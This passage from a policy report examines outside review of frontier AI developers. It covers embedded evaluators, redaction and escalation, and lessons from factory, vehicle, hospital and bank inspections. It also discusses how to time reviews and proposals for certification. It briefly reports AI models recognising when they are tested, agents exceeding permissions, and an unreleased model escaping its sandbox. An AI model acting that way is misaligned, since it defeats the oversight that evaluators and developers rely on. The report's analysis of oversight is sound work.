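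| Escalation | No formal procedure in METR's account of the Anthropic exercise | A named senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body |

A developer can give evaluators extensive access and still keep them from examining an awkward problem. For example, Wijk and colleagues could not judge whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The proposed right to request more information would help only if evaluators could also widen the scope of the evaluation when they found something unexpected.

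METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments and relies on donations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions.

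Their report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the removals matter without seeing what was removed. In the November review of Anthropic, METR's statement was a warning instead.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, so that a developer can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar rule that would still let developers remove commercially sensitive information. That exception might cover many of Anthropic's redactions in November, since commercial sensitivity was one of McCandlish's reasons for them. How much developers could remove would depend largely on who decides what is commercially sensitive.

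Another option is an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings but require it to disclose that a review took place. This might persuade more developers to participate, but they could then suppress the reports that the public most needed to see. Charnock and colleagues argue for guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

If a developer doesn't act on a finding, the evaluator needs somewhere else to take it. At Anthropic, the senior employee responsible would be McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, who has defended its redactions. The evaluator could then go to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not. METR did review two sections of that report.

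Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators eventually take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. Reporting to the European Commission would achieve more than reporting to the US testing centre, because the Commission can restrict a model while the centre can only advise. Evaluators would also need the right to report wrongdoing and legal protection for work done in good faith.

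### Developers' objections

Developers worry that embedded evaluators will learn trade secrets, including some unrelated to the review. For example, an evaluator might overhear engineers discussing a training method and later join a rival. Developers can require evaluators to use company laptops, keep them away from unrelated work, check their notes before they leave, and make them wait before taking a job with a competitor. Under strict enough rules, evaluators might pose less risk in some respects than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

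Having evaluators work on site can be safer than giving them remote access to the same material. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. If evaluators had remote access to a developer's most sensitive systems, a stolen key could do much more damage.

The legal objection is harder to answer. A private report can become evidence against the developer. A federal court, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Evaluators can agree to warn the developer about a legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive details confidential. But Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because a review that could never reveal wrongdoing would provide little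 assurance. As long as reviews are voluntary, a developer can avoid the risk by refusing them, which gives others a reason to refuse too.

Reviews also take staff time and could delay a release. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the work, and evaluators could test unfinished versions while training continues. A review might save time if it prevented an incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach had delayed its research.

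Running a review alongside development avoids delaying a release when evaluators find nothing serious. If they find a serious problem, the developer may have to delay the release to fix it. Promising that a review will never affect the schedule would therefore make the review much less useful.

### Whether a review has changed a release

Showing that an assessment changed a release decision requires a record of what the developer planned beforehand. The developer must also have received the finding before its final decision and then changed the model's release date, audience or safeguards. There must also be evidence that the finding caused the change, such as a statement from the developer or meeting minutes. Otherwise, a developer could claim that a delay it already wanted was a response to evaluators.

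No published embedded assessment is known to meet this test. Anthropic's quick repair of its monitoring comes closest, because it improved a safeguard on agents the company was already using. But the gap in monitoring was a bug, so Anthropic could fix it without changing its mind about whether or how to use the agents.

When METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response to its criticism. That would change the company's argument for safety but would not by itself change a release. At OpenAI, the evaluators arrived after the breach, and the company attributed its slowdown to the breach.

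More recently, Anthropic decided on 30 November to delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks. METR had reported on the company's pace less than a month earlier. But Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. In September, well before METR finished its work, he had also called for the industry to slow down. METR's findings may have strengthened his view, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic would have started training on time without them.

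Some reviews may have changed releases without the public knowing. Developers could make it easier to tell whether a review had an effect by giving evaluators the planned release date and safeguards before it begins, then letting them publish whether either changed and why.

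## What other industries show about inspections and audits

Outside review of frontier AI developers is too new to have much of a record. Inspectors have visited factories, garages, hospitals and banks for much longer, and researchers have measured how these visits affect conduct. The effects depend heavily on who picks the inspector and whether anyone checks the inspector's work.

### Who chooses and pays the inspector

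In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Each factory picks and pays its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to please the factory, even though a firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

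Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that many of these audits were false. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

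The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half of them by lottery for a two-year reform with four parts:

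- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the reform, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

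About six months after the last audits, plants in the reform also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from a truthful report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

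The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the plants in the reform when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose a lenient auditor, paying auditors from a central fund would achieve little, and auditors would still gain business by being lenient despite occasional rechecks of their work.

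Competition between inspectors can make this problem worse. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by making the test easier to pass. A garage that fails a car also risks losing future repair work worth far more than the fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

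Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for its make, model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars failed, this amounts to about one fewer failure in every 80.

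The researchers inferred leniency from these pass rates and didn't observe anyone cheating. But several patterns support their explanation. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages. New stations, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones.

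Government checks didn't remove the competitive pressure on emissions-testing stations to pass cars. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stations still competed by giving drivers the results they wanted, while other people breathed the exhaust. The interests of customers and outsiders also differ in AI, which limits how well competition can protect people from a careless developer.

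New York's fixed price also shows why controlling the fee may not be enough. Apart from possible repair work, the station made the same money on the day of the test whether the car passed or failed, but it wanted the driver to come back. In Gujarat, plants in the reform couldn't reward an auditor with future business.

### When inspectors come, and how often

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice every 18 to 36 months. According to AcademyHealth, each inspection takes a week, and a hospital that loses its accreditation may have to close. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied whether patients do better while the inspectors are there.

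*Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys* compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 2008 to 2012, and all the patients had Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The main result, according to Healthcare Dive, was that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks.

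The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment, the fall was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be almost zero or about twice the estimate. Healthcare Dive reports that teaching hospitals could prevent about 3,600 deaths a year if they stayed as vigilant all year as during inspections, which assumes staff could keep up the extra effort.

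The improvement didn't seem to come from the things inspectors check, such as infection control. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers suggested that staff were more careful in general because they knew someone was watching.

The effect probably didn't last long at full strength. Inspection weeks are compared with a group of weeks that includes the three after each inspection, so the difference would have been smaller if death rates had stayed just as low afterward. But the comparison combines the weeks before and after, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect faded.

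This study also can't show that surprise inspections work better than announced ones, because all its inspections were unannounced. Surprise makes last-minute preparation harder, but staff know about the inspection once it begins. In Gujarat, plants knew the audit dates and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. The engineers' unannounced rechecks made doing so less useful.

Evidence is mixed on whether accreditation improves hospitals over the longer term. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, found 15 studies that reported better outcomes for patients and five that found no benefit. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant improvement and a possible increase in deaths that the researchers couldn't explain.

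Bank examinations provide better evidence of a lasting effect. Comparing banks examined often with those examined rarely would be misleading, because regulators visit troubled banks more often. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) avoided this problem by using a size threshold in US law. Healthy banks below the threshold could go 18 months between examinations, while larger ones could go only 12.

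Banks just above the asset threshold went about 98 fewer days between examinations, on average, than banks just below it. The threshold rose from $250 million to $500 million during the study period, which let the researchers separate the effect of examinations from anything else that changes when a bank reaches either size.

Examining a bank 100 days sooner reduced its share of bad loans by 0.64 percentage points the following year. It also raised the bank's return on equity, a measure of profit, by 1.68 percentage points from an average of about 12%. Three years later, the share of bad loans was still 0.43 percentage points lower, but the effect on profit had disappeared.

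The effect on bad loans is surprisingly large, since they made up only about 1% of lending on average, so its direction is probably more reliable than its size. Banks report their own bad loans, but this is unlikely to explain the fall. Rezende and Wu cite earlier research in which banks reported more bad loans after stricter examinations, because they followed the reporting rules more closely.

The result applies best to banks near the two thresholds. Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, objected that an earlier draft provided no general evidence about large US banks, and the final version includes a similar caveat. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, which uses a different method, found that banks receiving more attention from supervisors held safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less. The same pattern among AI developers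 would weaken their argument that closer review must hold them back commercially.

### Choosing and checking AI evaluators

None of these effect sizes can tell us how much a review would improve an AI developer's decisions. The findings about auditors' incentives are more likely to apply, because AI evaluators can also lose work or access by displeasing the company they review. Most current arrangements still leave the developer in control of who reviews it:

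| Condition | Reformed audits in Gujarat | METR's reviews inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 | Illinois audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Researchers, by lottery | Developer invites METR | Developer |
| Who pays | Central fund, at a flat rate | METR's donors; OpenAI also provided free use of its models | Developer, but the fee can't depend on the findings |
| Who rechecks the work | Independent engineers, for a random 20% of readings | No routine recheck known | No routine recheck known |
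| What the reviewed company knows about timing | Audit dates, but not recheck dates | Dates agreed in advance | An audit is due every year |
| Who can act on a bad result | State regulator, which can close a plant | Mainly the developer | Attorney general, if the developer broke the law |

If Duflo and colleagues are right, METR's refusal to take fees will probably do much less good while developers still choose their own reviewer. A regulator or an independent body could choose the reviewer instead.

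Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat because few organisations have the necessary skills. A new evaluator also needs time to understand a developer's systems, as the team at OpenAI found. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it would with a frontier developer.

The small number of frontier AI developers could make evaluators either more lenient or more careful. A New York garage loses one driver among thousands when it fails a car, while an AI evaluator that upsets one developer may lose a large share of its potential work. But an evaluator with only a few well-known clients also has more to lose if people discover it was lenient. Duflo and colleagues note that concentration can strengthen the effect of reputation, but they don't think this is enough without a regulator's oversight, given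 the recent history of auditing and credit ratings in the United States.

California may face a problem similar to New York's if the organisations it approves under SB 813 compete for developers' business. Their yearly reports to the state don't have to include findings about individual models, so they might not reveal that one organisation approves almost everything.

Evaluators would face the most pressure to be lenient about harm to people who aren't the developer's customers. A developer could attract customers by choosing an evaluator that is tough on faults that hurt them, but it would gain little business from a strict review of dangers to other people.

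Rechecking, one of the lessons from Gujarat, could be easier with AI because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas smoke from a factory disappears. A second team could later repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on that copy. The European Commission already has the power to test models, so it could do this itself. A review of the developer's monitoring or staff procedures would be much harder to repeat, because those practices may have changed by then.

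### Harm that is rare or new

Repeating an AI test would show whether the first evaluators did their work properly, but not whether the test measures the danger people care about. The engineers in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit. An AI evaluator can measure how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but it is much less clear how that score relates to the chance of a real disaster.

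Researchers study bank safety by measuring bad loans because they are far more common than bank failures. AI evaluators could likewise count early signs of trouble, such as gaps in a developer's monitoring or agents exceeding their permissions. But banks have failed often enough for researchers to learn which warning signs matter. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so a developer might improve its counts of these signs without becoming much safer.

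It would also take a long time to see whether reviews prevented catastrophes. Suppose 12 developers each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing one, and outside review halves it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be 30% without reviews and 55% with them, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the reviews worked. The hospital study could detect a difference of a fraction of a percentage point only because it covered a huge number of patients.

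AI models also change faster than most of what these studies examined. A bank may keep a loan for years, which could help explain why the effect of an examination was still visible three years later. If a developer fixes a fault in an AI model after a review, the benefit may disappear within months, when the developer replaces the model. Improvements to the developer's monitoring system might last longer, since the developer could use the same system with the next model.

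Surprise inspections are less useful when the product can detect a test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains that Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected likely laboratory tests and changed how the engines ran. The researchers interviewed for the article also linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating. AI models can sometimes recognise a test even if nobody designed them to, so hiding the date from the developer wouldn't necessarily hide the test from the model. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also examining records of how models behave in ordinary use.

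Measurement problems do less to weaken the lesson about penalties. More honest audits in Gujarat mainly changed the behaviour of plants that expected the regulator to punish them severely. So more honest reviews of AI developers would probably achieve more in the EU, where the Commission can restrict a model, than in Illinois, where an unfavourable audit doesn't stop a release.

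## How often to review, and what should trigger a review

The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model, but only if it learns about the danger in time. An old review may describe a model that the developer has since improved or replaced. Reviews go out of date more quickly when models are improving faster.

### How much changes between reviews

If a measured ability doubles every T months and reviews are τ months apart, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(τ/T) between reviews.

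One widely used measure of AI capability is the length of task a model can complete, counted as the time a human expert would need. METR publishes these figures for software tasks. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used them to estimate that the length of tasks leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled about every four months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, task length grows eightfold between annual reviews and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. If a developer's best model could handle one-hour tasks at one annual review, its best model at the next could handle tasks that take a full working day.

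Estimated progress on cybersecurity tasks is somewhat slower. AISI put the doubling time on its own tests at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

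| Doubling time | Growth in a month | In three months | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (software tasks, METR's data) | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months (cyber tasks, AISI, February 2026) | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 5.7 months (cyber tasks, Lyptus) | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 8 months (cyber tasks, AISI, November 2025) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

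AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by about 40% in three months, so a legislature that had set a review interval using the older figure would soon have needed a shorter one. Slow reporting also makes published results older. If each quarterly report describes tests done two months earlier, the newest published results are five months old by the time the next report appears. With a four-month doubling time, task length would have grown 2.4 times since those tests.

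Danger need not grow at the same rate. An increase from one hour to eight may add little danger if a serious attack would take an expert a month, while a much smaller increase could add a lot if it lets a model finish such an attack for the first time. AISI also warns that its results don't show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. By May 2026, the best models were succeeding at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure those models' abilities precisely.

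### Four ways to time a review

Evaluators who visit on fixed dates can find problems that nobody has reported, compare results over time, and check whether earlier repairs still work. But they may miss a lot between visits. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of a system that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March, its abilities may be substantially different.

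Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that knows the date of a review can tidy its documents and influence how staff behave. It could also start a risky project the day after the evaluators leave and finish before they return. Evaluators can make this harder by examining records from the whole period since their last visit.

Event-triggered reviews can respond to changes in a model's abilities, an agent's permissions or the state of a safeguard. But the developer usually notices these changes first and often decides whether they warrant a review. For example, the EU's code of practice names access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a report, but Kwon and Casper note that the developer judges whether the change is material.

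Suppose a developer promises a review after any change that raises a test score by more than 10%. It then makes eight changes that each raise the score by 9%. The score almost doubles (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99) without triggering a review. The developer may not have planned this. Measuring the increase from the last review instead of the last change would fix the problem, because the second change would bring the total increase to 19% and trigger a review.

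A trigger tied to new models can also miss large improvements to an existing one. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The later version completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Unannounced visits make evaluators more likely to see how a developer normally works, and the chance of a visit encourages good practice in between. A short lapse can still escape notice. If evaluators visit in one random week of each 13-week quarter, a risky practice that lasts three weeks has a 23% chance of coinciding with the visit. After the visit, the developer also knows that there won't be another until the next quarter. If evaluators instead drew lots every week, with a 1-in-13 chance of a visit, the developer could never rule out a visit the following week, and the average number of visits would stay the same.

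Surprise inspections are hard to arrange at a company with so many secrets. Charnock and colleagues say the developer may need time to vet evaluators, find staff to supervise them and prepare laptops, and might have to pause a large training run. A developer could use these preparations to stall, so evaluators would need to be vetted in advance. Hospital deaths fall slightly during surprise inspections, which suggests that a developer's staff may also behave differently once a visit begins.

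Evaluators who stay at the company continuously can investigate an incident without first negotiating access, and can check that a repair keeps working. Each American nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. The developer can't plan around scheduled visits, but employees could move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. Evaluators may also become too friendly with the people they review. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' co-workers based elsewhere should periodically check their findings. Even a permanent team will miss things, because it can read only a small part of what a developer's agents do.

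Charnock and colleagues favour continuous review. Where this isn't yet possible, they recommend scheduled reviews plus extra ones after important events. This seems a sensible compromise, since scheduled reviews can pick up gradual changes that never trigger an extra review.

OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators provide for long but temporary visits. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. That is much longer than the six days METR and Redwood had, but the length of tasks that models can complete could double before the team leaves.

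### Why public release is too late

Kwon and Casper note that a developer's staff may use a model for months before releasing it, often in versions that don't refuse harmful requests. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, so a review tied to release would have come too late to prevent it.

If reviews start only at release, a model that never goes on sale would never be reviewed. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that this could happen to some of their newest models, which had become harder to control in internal tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). *AI Behind Closed Doors* had earlier suggested that companies may also release less to keep an advantage over competitors.

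A review at release comes too early to catch other harms. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up over months of use. Testers can't observe this buildup before anyone has used the model.

### What could trigger an earlier review

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has called for legislation that would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists risk assessment as the first of five principles. Anthropic has already begun assessing the risks of both training and internal use voluntarily, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

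When training starts, there is no new model to test, but evaluators can still ask whether the developer could protect the model from theft and whether any planned training tasks would reward cheating. A delay at this stage can be useful. Postponing the initial training of its next model helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But Anthropic has acknowledged that its checks before training missed some problematic tasks, so evaluators also need to test versions of the model that the developer saves during training.

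A capability threshold could trigger a review during training or soon afterwards. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on a limit that none will pass until they can monitor their models better. He proposes perplexity as one measure. It shows how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in test data, and lower is better. On a sample of OpenAI's code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they would be.

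A perplexity figure is harder to dispute than a "material" change, but it can mislead. Further training may make a model more capable without affecting the perplexity the developer measured earlier. Exame also notes that developers use different data, so the same figure could mean different things at two companies. Pachocki would therefore combine perplexity with other measures.

The date of a model's first internal use can be hard to pin down, because staff may gradually go from trying a model to relying on it. The laws in California and New York refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. A better trigger might be a specific permission, such as the first time a model can change important company code or start a training run without a person's approval, which the developer's access records would show. Amodei also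 proposes a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successors, which could give evaluators time to finish.

Developers find an incident the hardest trigger to dismiss. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. But by the time an incident triggers a review, the damage may already have happened. Counting a safeguard's failure as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, would start some reviews sooner.

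### When a review is worth the delay

Waiting for a review can hurt a developer's competitive position. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A review is worth waiting for only if its findings could change the developer's decision, for example by leading it to add a safeguard or release the model to fewer people.

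Here is an invented example. A developer is ready to release a model, and these are the odds and costs:

- The model has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, which would cause $5 billion of harm after release.
- A three-week review has a 60% chance of finding the fault if it exists.
- Each week of delay costs $30 million, and repairing the fault would take another ten weeks.

There is a 5% chance of a fault and a 60% chance that the review would find it, so the review has a 3% chance of finding a fault. If it does, the repair avoids $5 billion of harm and costs $300 million in further delay, for a gain of $4.7 billion. The expected gain is 3% of that, or $141 million. Waiting three weeks for the review costs $90 million, leaving an expected net gain of $51 million. If the chance of a fault were below about 3.2% instead of 5%, the review would not be worth the wait.

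False alarms can outweigh the benefits of a review. If evaluators wrongly reported a serious fault in 20% of sound models, and the developer spent ten weeks trying to repair each one, the expected cost would rise by $57 million and the review would do slightly more harm than good.

Whether a developer would choose a review also depends on how much of the harm it would pay for. Suppose it would bear only a fifth of the harm, or $1 billion, but all the costs of delay. Finding the fault would then save it $700 million after the cost of repair. A 3% chance of saving that much is worth $21 million, less than the $90 million cost of waiting, so the developer would skip the review even though it benefits society as a whole. If the developer would bear only 5% of the harm, or $250 million, it would not spend $300 million to repair a fault it already knew about. The review could then prevent the harm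 only if someone else could stop the release or make delay cheaper for the developer than going ahead.

A review costs less if it starts during training. If evaluators did two of the three weeks of work before training ended, the delay would cost $30 million instead of $90 million. The review would then be worthwhile for society even if the chance of a fault were only about 1.1%.

A similar calculation can help set the interval between routine reviews. Suppose each review costs C, new faults appear at a rate of λ per month, and each causes harm of h per month until the next review finds it. With reviews τ months apart, a fault lasts τ/2 months on average, so review costs and harm together average C/τ + λhτ/2 per month. This total is lowest when τ = √(2C/(λh)).

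If a review costs $2 million, a fault appears every ten months on average, and each fault does $10 million of harm a month until a review finds it, then reviewing every two months minimizes the combined cost of reviews and harm, at $2 million a month. The combined cost would be about $2.2 million a month with quarterly reviews and $6.2 million with annual ones. If faults were four times as harmful, the best interval would be one month.

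These figures are also invented, and the formula assumes that every review finds every fault, that the developer fixes each fault immediately, and that harm accumulates gradually. If a fault could cause a catastrophe the first time someone used the model, even monthly reviews might come too late, and the review would have to happen before that first use.

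## Forms that a regular contested review could take

A well-timed review can still be one-sided if nobody has the job of challenging the developer. Most proposals for reviewing frontier models let someone test a model and write a report, but few give that person a reason to argue against its release, which a contested review needs.

The forms below come from pending bills, developers' own proposals and the procedures of other industries.

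| Form | Who examines the model | Who argues against release | Who decides | Is it contested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government certification | Agency or licensed testers | Nobody in particular | Agency | Only if the developer appeals against a refusal |
| Industry standards body | The body's staff | Its staff, in disciplinary cases | A panel with industry members | Partly, and usually after a violation |
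| Licensed private verifiers | Verifiers | Nobody in particular | Developer, unless a regulator can act on the report | No |
| Safety case with a risk cap | Regulator's specialists | The same specialists | Regulator | Partly |
| Common stress test | Regulator | Nobody | Regulator, by a fixed rule | No |
| Expiring approval | Developer, then regulator | Members of the public, in some countries | Regulator | Sometimes |
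| Hearing with a funded opponent | Opponent and regulator | Opponent | Panel or regulator | Yes |
| Examination by rivals | Rival developers | Rival developers | Developer, in the 2025 trial | Only if someone else rules on the objections |

### Certification with power to block a release

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, proposes treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Developers would have to submit any model above a threshold of computing power to a qualified outside tester, who would assess four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the release, or reverse it if the model was already on sale. Anthropic published a similar legislative framework at the same time.

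Amodei's proposals of 30 November go further, because the government could also block training and internal use. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, explains that an agency could hold back any model too capable for its safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei also considered limiting the computing power developers spend on research. He prefers blocking because it rewards safety work by letting developers with better safeguards release their models sooner, whereas a computing limit would give them no advantage.

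An aircraft maker and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on how the maker will show that a design meets each safety rule, and the maker then submits the results. The FAA can refuse a certificate or ground the aircraft later. It also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, partly because they know the aircraft best. Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017 without fully understanding a new flight-control feature. Two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded the aircraft in March 2019. An AI regulator with too few specialists might well delegate checks to developers in the same way.

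Aircraft certification is also slow, usually taking at least five years for a new type. Customers would replace an AI model several times in that period. An AI agency would have to finish its review in weeks, so it would need to start work on unfinished versions of a model.

Amodei wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. This is reasonable, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly a government can act against a developer that refuses its terms. Written reasons, a fixed list of dangers and a quick appeal to a court would make the agency's power harder to abuse. But if only refusals can be appealed, the agency will hear mostly from developers.

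It is unclear how much of this Anthropic will support in practice. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote on X, in a post that Common Dreams reproduced, that the company had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. An agency that found weak monitoring but no sign of a coming attack would have to allow the release.

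Other critics doubt that approving models one at a time can work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine what a model might do later, so dangerous development could continue with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the federal government has comprehensive rules.

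### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to build later ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that an agency could extend this wait, with narrow exceptions for safety work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times.

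A developer would keep working with its older models during the wait, so the successor would be delayed by less than the full wait. Suppose the successor takes 12 months to build with the old model, and the new model doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the work takes six months. With a 90-day wait, the developer does a quarter of the work in the first three months and the rest in another four and a half, so the successor arrives a month and a half late.

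In general, the delay is w(1 − 1/k), where w is the length of the wait and k is the factor by which the new model speeds up research. If the model made research ten times as fast, the 90-day wait would extend the work from 1.2 months to 3.9. The rule therefore has little effect while models help modestly and a large effect once they do most of the research. This fits Amodei's comparison with the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

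It also partly supports the view of Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, that the proposals would still let progress accelerate dramatically. If new models doubled the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay each successor by only a week.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. A team might improve a model's coding ability and describe the project as work on monitoring. Embedded evaluators could check who used the model and for what, but they would need the authority to reject the company's description.

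### OpenAI's review without a veto

OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) examines it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, the federal testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

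Khan points out that this rule would be weakest when the centre was busiest. Suppose five developers each release six models a year that need evaluation, and each evaluation takes a team six weeks. A centre with two teams could evaluate about 17 of the 30 models, and the other 13 could go on sale without a finished evaluation.

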